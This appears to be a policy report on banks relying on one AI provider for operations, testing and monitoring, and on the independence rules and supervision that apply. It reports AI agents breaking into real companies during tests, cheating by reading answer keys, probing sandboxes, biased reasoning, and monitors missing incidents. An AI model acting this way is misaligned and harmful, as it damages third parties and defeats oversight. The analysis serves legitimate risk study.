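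The same habits would do real damage at a bank. An operator that has learned only the final balance counts may add an entry just to make the ledger balance. A tester that explains away failures will leave a flaw out of its report, and a monitor that looks for loopholes will let a breach through. The three agents wouldn't need to coordinate or even have information about one another for this to happen, as long as each had the same habit.

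The habit can also spoil the bank's tests. Robinson (2026) describes how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, downloaded a security test's materials from a public code site while taking the test and read the answer key. A bank that scores a model on cases with known answers has to keep those answers out of the model's reach.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report more serious behaviour in simulations. Models from leading developers, acting as agents, covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These actions correspond fairly closely to failures of the bank's programmer, operator and monitor. But they are case studies from invented scenarios, so they don't show how often a deployed model would do the same.

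Anthropic's account of training Mythos 5 shows how a developer can unintentionally release a model with such a flaw. Anthropic had built some training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that early versions of these tasks made the model lazy, so the company trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and another without. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, which look for behaviour the developer didn't want, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic expected customers to find it more usable too, so it chose that one. The company now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour.

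### Models that attacked real companies during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. In response, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs.

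Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, took credentials and reached a database of customer-facing production data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
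| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Wrote that it was in a simulation and continued |
| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
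| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

In July Anthropic blamed the test set-up. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left the connection open. The models therefore treated real computers as part of the exercise. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the models' aims. A harness is the software that runs a test.

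Anthropic changed this explanation within weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, named two faults in the models alongside the security failure, and Anthropic described both faults in detail in September. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

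The evidence for the later explanation is better. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the material it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw single pieces of the same evidence without the preceding work, they were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but it did so poorly in the middle of a task.

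The July report had also described it as somewhat reassuring that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran the decision, that model stopped only about 5% of the time, so the original stop was probably luck.

None of this could have happened without the open connection. But a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute makes it hard to blame everything on a configuration error. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. Robinson reports that in the worst case, the model invented identities and tried to influence the volunteers who maintain real open-source software. The institute said these attempts failed and that it found no real-world harm.

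*Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026) presented the July incidents as models breaking out of their sandboxes, or isolated environments. OpenAI's models did break out, but Anthropic's used a connection that people had left open. A bank needs to guard against both. A stronger barrier helps prevent breakouts, but someone also has to check for connections left open.

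The incidents are also weak evidence of hidden aims in the stronger sense. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

A bank's tester, however, works in conditions closer to those of the incidents than the operator or the monitor does, because it is told to attack something and Anthropic relaxes some safeguards for approved security teams. The prompts in the incidents also left out which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have prevented the incidents, and Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue an attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

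There is also some experimental evidence about the operator's job. Anthropic gave its models simulated tasks in programming, data engineering and systems administration that they could finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. The newer Claude Opus 5 tried in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. The newer models did much better, but the boundaries were artificial and the models may have noticed.

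### Months without an alarm

The earliest of the three incidents in the July report happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had identified all three by the next day. It already had the transcripts, but nobody had been looking for this kind of event. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

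The fourth incident, which happened in January, went unnoticed for longer because the AI agent that carried out Anthropic's July search overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff came across the transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was preparing an independent investigation.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that finds the cases its designers knew about may still miss other kinds. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

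The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another lapse, after which Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the affected conversations for harmful biological content. Staff then read the 62 high-risk transcripts that came neither from the company's own teams nor from deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic concluded that there were more likely to be "other, similar issues unknown to us".

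In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about the July incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs an organisation that campaigns for outside verification, so he has a position to defend. The argument fits Anthropic's incidents well but OpenAI's less well, because Hugging Face had independently detected that break-in and begun to contain it before OpenAI's announcement.

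The delay suggests that when a bank's AI provider also runs the monitor, serious problems may go unnoticed for months. Anthropic had strong reasons to want to know that its models were attacking strangers, and it had complete records, but it still took between three and seven months to find out. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it hid the incidents once it knew of them. A bank's compliance failures will usually be less dramatic than an intrusion, and therefore harder to spot.

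Better monitoring would have helped in the three July incidents. Anthropic tested its current safeguards on them and found that the hacking filters on its public models would have blocked all three. A safeguard in Claude Code that denies dangerous actions would have stopped two, but it would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the other two. Hacking filters are hard to use on a model that tests a bank's systems, though, because the tests involve hacking.

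### What the risk reports claim

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models might have harmful aims. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released with Mythos Preview in April, rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. In August the company raised the rating to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

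Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, in which a bad aim influences a model's behaviour nearly everywhere, from misalignment that depends on context. The report argues that an unknown and severe aim of the pervasive kind is "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims. Experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests each make such an aim "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how Anthropic trained the models in question each make it "somewhat unlikely".

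The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims supporting it. That is reasonable if the claims could be wrong for unrelated reasons, but much less so if they share a blind spot. For the same reason, a bank can't multiply the miss rates of two similar testers to estimate how often both will miss a flaw. The alignment tests had already failed once. Anthropic acknowledges that they gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5.

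The hidden flaws that most concern a bank appear only with a certain document, phrase or type of task. For these flaws, the report instead claims that the expected harm is low. One limitation it lists is that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The report is also mainly about catastrophes, so a model that regularly missed one type of error in payment software could cost a bank a great deal without affecting the report's conclusion.

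METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it removed nothing. The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment, which deserves little weight as an independent opinion because a hidden flaw in Claude could affect that review too.

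System cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and faults, give more detail on particular behaviour. In its September assessment, Anthropic says earlier cards had described milder versions of the faults behind the incidents. For example, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that biased reasoning still occurs in Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but much less often than in older models. A customer who reads these cards learns about faults the provider has looked for and found, but Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents.

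### What only the provider can examine

Anthropic investigated the incidents with tools that its customers don't have. Its researchers read the models' full written reasoning, looked at their internal activity, examined versions from different points in training and searched the training records. They also trained an alternative version of Mythos 5 with more of the tasks that reward accepting failure. This version averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

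Even so, they found no single root cause, and they sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. A bank can usually only send a model prompts and read the answers, so it can't search the training data for planted documents or check whether its tester and operator learned from the same source.

Asking a model whether it was biased isn't an adequate way to find out. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its reasoning just after a harmful step in its own run, the model admitted bias about 23% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 nearly always acknowledged the bias when shown the same transcript. That is encouraging, but they were judging another model's conduct and might be less frank about their own.

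The separate copies of Mythos 5 that judged the evidence correctly differed from the one that misjudged it only in what they had seen beforehand. A customer with ordinary access may therefore still catch some errors by giving the monitor the raw records without the operator's account of them, even if both run on the same model. This should help with flaws that develop during a long task, but it won't help with a planted trigger in the records themselves.

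### When no other tester is as strong

All of these flaws are harder to detect from outside when the model is more capable. A bank can't judge whether a strong tester's report is complete unless it has someone who could have found whatever is missing.

In the earlier example of ten withheld flaws, suppose a second tester rechecks all the code. If it has a 50% chance of finding each flaw, it is almost certain to find at least one (1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%). If it has only a 2% chance of finding each flaw, its chance of finding any is 18%. The bank will then most likely hear nothing, and it may wrongly take this as confirmation.

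A common way to estimate what two searches have missed can mislead the bank even further. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing some, then checking how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Suppose one software tester reports 30 flaws, another reports 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second tester found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are 50 in total. The two testers found 38 different flaws between them, so they missed 12.

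Now suppose the second tester is weaker and finds only 20 easy flaws, all of them among the 30 that the stronger tester reported. Because it found two-thirds of the stronger tester's list, it appears to have found two-thirds of all the flaws. The estimated total is therefore 30, which suggests that the stronger tester missed nothing. The estimate would still be 30 if the software also contained 20 difficult flaws that the stronger tester had overlooked or left out of its report.

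These risks don't justify using a worse tester, because an independent tester that finds few flaws is of little use. The bank should fix the flaws a strong tester reports, but it shouldn't treat the report as proof that the rest of the code is sound.

How long a provider stays ahead therefore matters. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, few outsiders could have judged how much it missed. By July OpenAI's models had found and exploited an unknown vulnerability during a test, so Anthropic was not the only company with a model capable of such work. A bank with access to strong models from both companies could then compare their findings, which would have been very difficult in April. The comparison would still miss any flaw that both models overlook, including one that came from the same poisoned pages.

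## Rules that already require an independent tester or auditor

A bank can choose whether to compare two models, but several rules already require someone independent to test or audit its systems. Suppose a bank runs its payments and ledgers on one provider's model, and its own security staff use another copy of that model to attack those systems. The staff choose the targets, read the raw output and sign the report. Most of the rules allow this if the staff are independent, and any that forbid it do so for reasons unrelated to the model.

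### Routine tests under EU law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms, including the Frankfurt banks that Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan own. Its articles on testing, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, require all but the smallest firms to test, at least once a year, every system that supports a critical or important function. The testers must be "independent parties, whether internal or external". A firm that uses its own staff must give them enough resources and avoid conflicts of interest in designing and carrying out the test.

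The articles don't define independence any further. On a natural reading, the bank's security staff qualify if they didn't build the payment system, don't run it and don't answer to the people who do.

Using the provider's model doesn't change that, because the staff are the independent party and the model is a tool they use. Article 24 lists tools as part of a testing programme, and Article 25 names scanning software and source code reviews as suitable tests. A supervisor could still object to the test's design if the bank let the provider pick the targets or decide which findings to display.

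DORA also requires firms to confirm that they have fully dealt with every weakness the tests identify. If the operator makes an error and the tester misses it, the bank can comply with this rule without fixing the error.

### Simulated attacks on the largest banks

Firms whose failure could damage the financial system must undergo a harder test, called threat-led penetration testing, at least every three years. It is a secret attack on their live systems that copies the methods of real criminals or hostile states. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed standards, which apply by default to banks that regulators have designated as systemically important and to payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks.

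Most of these firms may use their own staff as testers if the supervisor approves, but they must hire outsiders for every third test. *DORA*, from Austria's financial regulator (FMA), confirms that banks the European Central Bank (ECB) classes as significant may use only external testers. The Commission's standards treat a mixed team as internal, so adding a few outsiders to an in-house team isn't enough.

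If the bank in the example is significant, its own staff therefore can't run this test, whichever model they use. The bank could hire a security firm instead, but the criteria for choosing testers don't prohibit that firm from using the model that runs the bank's operations.

Those criteria are about people. External testers must supply detailed CVs, copies of their certificates and five references from earlier work. The team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of attacking systems under contract and two more testers with at least two years each. Its range of skills must include deceiving staff and breaking into buildings, and its insurance must cover misconduct and negligence.

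The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter for threat intelligence providers than for external testers. Before the attack, a separate threat intelligence provider researches who might target the bank and how. Its assigned staff may not defend the bank at the same time, or provide any other service that may create a conflict with the bank or a technology supplier involved in the test. The parallel rule for external testers bars only people who work for, or supply, a threat intelligence provider that is also defending one of the parties. An AI company that supplied only the testers would fall outside that wording, although DORA's general requirement for independent parties would still apply.

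A shared provider could have more trouble with secrecy than with the conflict rules. The bank's defenders, including any who work for its suppliers, must not know about the test while it is running. If the testers' model runs on the provider's servers, the provider may be able to see the attack in its logs. The bank would have to make sure that nobody at the provider warned colleagues who help defend the bank's systems.

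DORA also allows a supplier to hire the external tester of its own service. It can do so when a test could harm its other customers and the supplier and the banks agree on a pooled test covering several banks. An AI company with customers in every industry could easily qualify. One bank directs the test, which limits the supplier's influence, but the tester still has a contract with the company whose product it is attacking, a relationship similar to the one between the Gujarat factories and their auditors.

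Regulators received 111 responses when they consulted on a draft of the standards. According to the Council of the European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.2.2025* (2025), respondents mostly thought the requirements for testers and threat intelligence providers were too strict, because the market had too few of both. In exceptional circumstances, the final version lets a bank hire a team that does not meet all the criteria, if the bank reduces the resulting risks and records how.

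### Payment cards and US federal systems

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a private standard that card companies enforce through contracts, covers organisations that store, process or transmit card data. Requirement 11.4 calls for penetration tests from both inside and outside the organisation's network. WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed* and *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* give the same conditions for both. A qualified employee or outside firm must do the test at least every 12 months and after any significant change. The tester must have "organizational independence" but doesn't need to be one of the industry's accredited assessors.

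Schellman, a firm that assesses compliance with the standard, says in-house testers must be organisationally separate from the people who manage the systems and can't be ultimately responsible for securing them. Schellman sells both assessments and penetration tests to the same clients, so it benefits from a narrow definition of independence, but its reading fits the standard's wording.

The bank's security staff could fail this requirement without using AI. They would fail if the people who test the card system by attacking it also configure its firewalls and install its patches, because they would be testing their own defences. A separate team of testers passes, even if it uses the provider's model.

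The duty to retest after a significant change may matter more as AI spreads. If an agent processes card payments and the provider replaces its model, the bank should arguably test again. The standard is unclear on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

Federal agencies must use NIST's catalogue of controls, and banks may adopt it. One control, CA-2(1), reproduced in SPARTA's *CA-2(1)*, requires independent assessors or assessment teams to check an organisation's controls. Another, CA-8(1), requires an independent "agent or team" for penetration tests. NIST includes CA-8(1) in its set of controls for high-impact systems, where a failure could do severe harm.

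The guidance in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(1) Independent Penetration Testing Agent Or Team* describes independent testers as "individuals or groups" with no actual or perceived conflict of interest over the development, operation or management of the target. "Agent" in the title has its older meaning of someone who acts for another. The bank's staff qualify if they don't develop, operate or manage the target. The provider develops part of the target and may also operate it, but under this control it counts only as the supplier of the staff's testing tool.

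NIST draws some distinction between running a tool and testing a system. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, penetration testing "goes beyond automated vulnerability scanning" and requires demonstrable skill and experience. Even with a good scanner, an employee who only starts a scan and forwards the results has probably not done a penetration test.

### Enron and the auditor's other work

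The strictest ban on combining jobs applies to company auditors and was a response to the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other services. Those figures were public because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had just begun requiring companies to disclose what else they bought from their auditors. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit in the 1990s.

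Enron used a network of partnerships to hide debts and losses. In late 2001 it admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million over four years, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. An investigation for Enron's board found that Andersen, the company's auditor, had charged $5.7 million for advice on some of these partnerships and then approved the accounting for them. Andersen staff shredded large quantities of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had almost disappeared.

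Nobody can say how much the consulting fees influenced Andersen's audit. The audit fee of $25 million a year already gave Andersen good reason not to upset the client, and research on auditors who also sell consulting has produced mixed results. The advice on the partnerships is easier to judge, because Andersen was reviewing arrangements it had helped to design.

The U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* in July of that year. Section 201 makes it unlawful for an accounting firm to sell certain services to a company while auditing it. These include bookkeeping, designing or implementing financial information systems, internal audit and management functions. The company's audit committee has to approve most other services in advance. Section 203 requires the lead audit partner to leave the audit after five years.

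Under SEC Rule 2-01, an auditor loses its independence if it operates a client's information system, or designs one that produces significant figures for the accounts, unless it is reasonable to conclude that the audit won't cover the results. The rule's general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. The SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* updated the rule in 2020 to concentrate on relationships more likely to threaten objectivity, but kept the ban on designing an audit client's systems. The key changes listed by the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2021) concern matters such as affiliates, loans and mergers.

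These restrictions don't apply in the bank example, because neither the bank's security staff nor the AI provider is its external auditor. The provider could design the ledger agents, run them and take over the bank's internal audit without breaking section 201, but an accounting firm that did even one of those things could not also be the bank's external auditor.

Congress treated auditors differently because outsiders such as investors can't inspect a bank's ledgers and rely on the auditor's opinion instead. A software supplier gives investors no such opinion. The bank can judge the software, its executives must certify the accounts, and its auditor checks the figures the software produces. Extending the ban to every software supplier would also have been costly, since many companies buy accounting and checking tools from the same firm.

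This works only if the auditor's check doesn't depend on the provider. Suppose the auditor uses the provider's model to look for suspicious entries in a ledger that the same model keeps. The model may fail to flag a wrong entry because of the same error that produced it. Section 201 is still satisfied, because the auditor has sold the bank only an audit, but no one has checked the entry independently.

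The ban does affect accounting firms that install AI. PwC, one of the firms that install Claude, has long audited both Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. While it audits them, it can't build Claude agents that keep their books, though Anthropic's own engineers can.

### If the provider's staff or an agent ran the test

Replacing the bank's staff changes the answers considerably. The table assumes that the target includes agents from the same provider.

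| Rule | Provider's staff run the test | An agent runs the test and no person directs it |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, routine tests | Hard to call independent, because they would be testing their employer's product | Probably acceptable only if an independent person or team answers for the test |
| DORA, threat-led tests | They count as external, but have the same problem with independence | Fails the normal criteria, which call for experienced people |
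| PCI DSS 11.4 | Fails if they manage or secure the card system; a separate team might pass | Unclear, because the wording is a qualified "resource" |
| NIST CA-8(1) | Fails, because their employer develops the target | The agent isn't an individual or group, so independence depends on who controls it |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 201 | No breach, because the provider isn't the external auditor | No breach, for the same reason |

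The rules deal fairly well with the most obvious conflict of interest, in which a provider's own staff judge its product. They are less clear about AI agents, because they don't define when a tool counts as the tester.

Suppose a security engineer gives an agent one instruction and goes home. Overnight the agent chooses its targets, attacks them, decides which results matter and writes the report. The engineer reads the summary in the morning and signs it. The engineer is formally the tester and has the right qualifications, but the agent made every decision those qualifications are meant to safeguard.

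DORA's threat-led tests are the hardest to hand over in this way. The testers report to the bank and the supervisor's test managers at least once a week. After the test, they replay the attack with the bank's defenders and review what each side did. An engineer who had only read a summary would struggle in those meetings. A routine annual test has no such stage, so a nominal tester could more easily go unnoticed.

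The exception for teams that fall short of the criteria might allow an agent to do the testing. The bank would have to show that it couldn't find qualified testers and explain how it had reduced the extra risk. DORA's own conditions would still apply, including insurance and either accreditation or a formal code of conduct. A company that sold an autonomous tester could perhaps meet these conditions for the agent.

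### Can these rules reach a shared model?

All these rules apply to people and organisations, so they can be criticised for not covering a model that two of those parties share. This criticism is largely right about correlated failure but only partly right about conflicts of interest.

The conflict rules are broad enough to cover some of what a provider might do remotely. NIST's guidance extends to perceived conflicts, and DORA's duty to avoid conflicts covers the design of a test that the firm's own staff carry out. If a provider secretly set its product to report fewer flaws in its own agents' code, the setting would be hard to discover. A supervisor who did discover it could reasonably say that the test was not free of conflicts, even though the bank's staff ran it.

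These rules define independence by who employs the testers, what else they do and what they stand to gain. Shared blind spots don't depend on anyone's interests, so a bank can meet all of these criteria and still have a coincident-failure ratio of 4.5.

Supervisors could act on this without a new law. DORA requires a "sound and comprehensive" testing programme that takes account of a firm's specific risks. A supervisor could argue that a programme isn't comprehensive if every test relies on the operator's own model. NIST's guidance, as Open Security Architecture reproduces it, leaves the required level of independence to a risk assessment, so a federal agency could decide that its most sensitive systems need a tester with a different model. These are only possible readings, and a bank that never considered which model its tester used wouldn't be breaking any express requirement.

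Recent guidance mostly leaves people responsible for the work. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which isn't legally binding, explains how significant banks should carry out threat-led tests. It makes the bank's management body accountable for ensuring the test is conducted safely and properly, and expects the testers to follow a rigorous and ethical method. The council that maintains PCI DSS published guidelines in 2025 that treat AI as a tool in compliance assessments and leave the human assessor responsible for the findings. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, issued guidance that year on what auditors should document about the AI tools they use.

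Making a person responsible gives them a reason to be careful and lets a court assign blame, but it doesn't help them see what the model left out. The British approach may be more useful here, because a written record of an auditor's tools could show that they use the same model as the client's ledger. The EU's standards could require something similar with little extra paperwork, since a bank already has to keep each external tester's CV, certificates and references on file and would only need to add the name of the model the tester used.

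## How financial supervisors treat AI suppliers

Financial supervisors also watch the suppliers that banks depend on. Their main worry is concentration risk, the danger that many functions or firms fail together because they depend on one supplier. If a provider's service goes down, the operator stops matching trades, the monitor stops clearing new clients and the tester's scan halts halfway. Every bank that uses the provider knows about the outage within minutes.

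A provider with a conflict of interest can run the service perfectly and deliver its reports on time. If those reports leave out flaws in code that the provider's own agent wrote, the bank may never find out.

Outages and slanted reports also need different remedies. A bank prepares for an outage with a backup supplier, a plan for leaving the provider and staff who can still do the work by hand. These measures don't reveal whether a report is incomplete. To catch a slanted report, the bank needs someone else to repeat some of the work, though that checker doesn't have to be able to take it over. A second provider can serve both purposes, but a standby model that is idle until the first one fails doesn't recheck any of the work.

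Correlated failure is as hard to notice as a slanted report, and if many banks use the same model, it can affect them all at once, as an outage does.

### US guidance that leaves out agents

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks and federal savings associations. These institutions hold $16.7 trillion, or 67% of all US bank assets, according to the OCC (2026). JPMorgan's main bank is one of them. Goldman's main bank has a New York charter, so the Federal Reserve and the state supervise it instead.

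In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) revised their joint guidance on the risks of models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A program that predicts loan losses from past defaults is a typical example. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing fast, so the guidance doesn't cover a Claude agent that tests, monitors or runs a customer's systems.

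The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and the agencies promised not to criticise a bank for departing from it. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that help banks detect money laundering, which is one of the monitor's functions.

The 2011 guidance that the agencies replaced called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by objective, informed people who can get it changed. According to the guidance, this depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A bank that applied the idea to its AI agents would address much of the conflict of interest, because a reviewer whose employer sells the agent has less incentive to criticize it. The bank would do less to prevent correlated failure, because two reviewers with good incentives, competence and influence can still make the same mistake.

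The April guidance also covers models that banks buy. FindKnowDo's *Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* explains that the bank or an outside party should validate such a model, monitor it and record any customisation. It adds that banks' existing governance practices should inform their controls on AI that the guidance excludes. A bank could therefore choose to validate the AI agents that operate, test and monitor its systems. But validation normally tests whether one model suits one purpose, so even if all three agents passed, the bank wouldn't know how often they miss the same error.

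### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its bank examiners, introduced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). Under a recent executive order, the US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean what it used to call artificial intelligence, along with the technology's future promise. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance still applies to the others.

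The OCC's supervisory framework for bank use of super intelligence helps examiners decide what to ask. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the framework creates no new expectations for banks and no enforceable requirements. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly.

The OCC groups the framework's 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Vendor risk comes under assurance, together with testing, documentation, internal audit and independent challenge. Under this grouping, a bank's handling of its vendors is part of the evidence that its controls work, so examiners have a reason to ask about more than outages.

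The OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation, and Morrison Foerster reports that the independence of testing may likewise depend on how important the use is. A bank could reasonably let one provider build and test a tool that drafts internal memos, but it would have a much harder time defending the same arrangement for an agent that sends payments.

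Examiners are to consider what could go wrong and how much power a bank has handed over, and to give less weight to how advanced the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting. This approach works well for an AI that runs a bank's systems. An AI that monitors them is harder to assess because it may only be able to raise alerts, so a bank could rate it as low-risk. Yet a missed alert can do more harm than a wrong ledger entry, so examiners should judge a monitor by the harm it is supposed to prevent.

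A bigger difficulty for a customer with one provider is that the framework covers one use at a time, and the OCC doesn't require banks to add up their AI risks across uses. In the earlier invented example, a bank that assessed its operator, tester and monitor separately would have expected 0.66 errors per 1,000 cases to escape. The true figure was 12.6, which the bank could find only by considering the three together.

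Morrison Foerster lists "interdependencies" among the factors a bank may use to rate an AI system's risk, and "concentrations" among the matters it may report internally. An examiner could cite either one when asking a bank which other jobs rely on the same provider or model. But both are optional under the framework, so a bank that had never listed those jobs wouldn't have broken any requirement in it.

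The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with AI assistance and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text. If supervisors rely on the same models as the banks, they could fail to ask about the same problems that the banks' own checks miss. Human review reduces that risk, but a reviewer will notice a bad question more easily than a missing one.

### Contracts, small banks and the power to criticise

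American supervisors have separate guidance on all kinds of suppliers. The 2023 version covers a contract from planning to termination and leaves the bank responsible for whatever it outsources. It also suggests checking that the bank avoids conflicts of interest when it chooses or oversees a supplier. That could apply to a bank such as Goldman, which has invested alongside Anthropic and helped sell its shares. The guidance is less useful when the supplier has the conflict because it sells both a product and the test of that product.

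On 11 September 2026, four agencies, including the National Credit Union Administration, proposed new guidance on third-party risk management, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists the document as a proposal and request for comment, alongside a statement on the companies that supply small banks' core systems.

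Small banks have a particular problem because they often buy most of their technology from a few such companies. The OCC (2025) asked them about this in November 2025 and counted AI and compliance tools among the essential services they buy. It was concerned that mergers among suppliers would weaken the pressure to offer small banks good products. If a core supplier builds one AI company's model into its ledger software, fraud alerts and security scanner, a small bank could also end up with one AI provider for all three without ever having signed a contract with it.

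State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them small. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the agencies' umbrella group published a guide to the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. For a small bank, the most useful document might be a list from its core supplier of the models in that supplier's products.

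Supervisors can also examine some suppliers directly, as the OCC does under the Bank Service Company Act, often together with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The Act mentions bookkeeping and accounting, so it seems to cover an agent that keeps a bank's ledgers. Attacking a bank's software to find its flaws is harder to describe as bookkeeping or accounting. Examiners might therefore find it easier to inspect the AI that runs a bank's systems than the AI that tests them, although the bank can judge the first one's work much more easily without help.

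American supervisors have made it harder for examiners to criticise banks. New standards issued in August 2026 direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and paperwork (Law360, *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators to scrap such policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

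The regulators' aim is sensible, because an examiner who spends a week on missing signatures has less time for dangerous loans. But when a bank's tester and operator share a model, the weakness can easily look like a matter of process because it has not lost the bank any money yet. A measured coincident-failure ratio would help an examiner by turning a general worry about independence into an estimate of how many payment errors will get through.

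### The UK oversees clouds

Under Britain's newest regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if the financial system depends on it, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee that supplier directly. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four, which are arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. They came under oversight on 13 July. The Treasury designated five more companies in November. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, although Google and Microsoft also build AI models.

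The UK regime addresses concentration risk. The FCA states that regulators oversee only the resilience of the services that designated suppliers provide to UK financial firms. These suppliers must manage the risks to those services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers, especially during a major incident. Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures.

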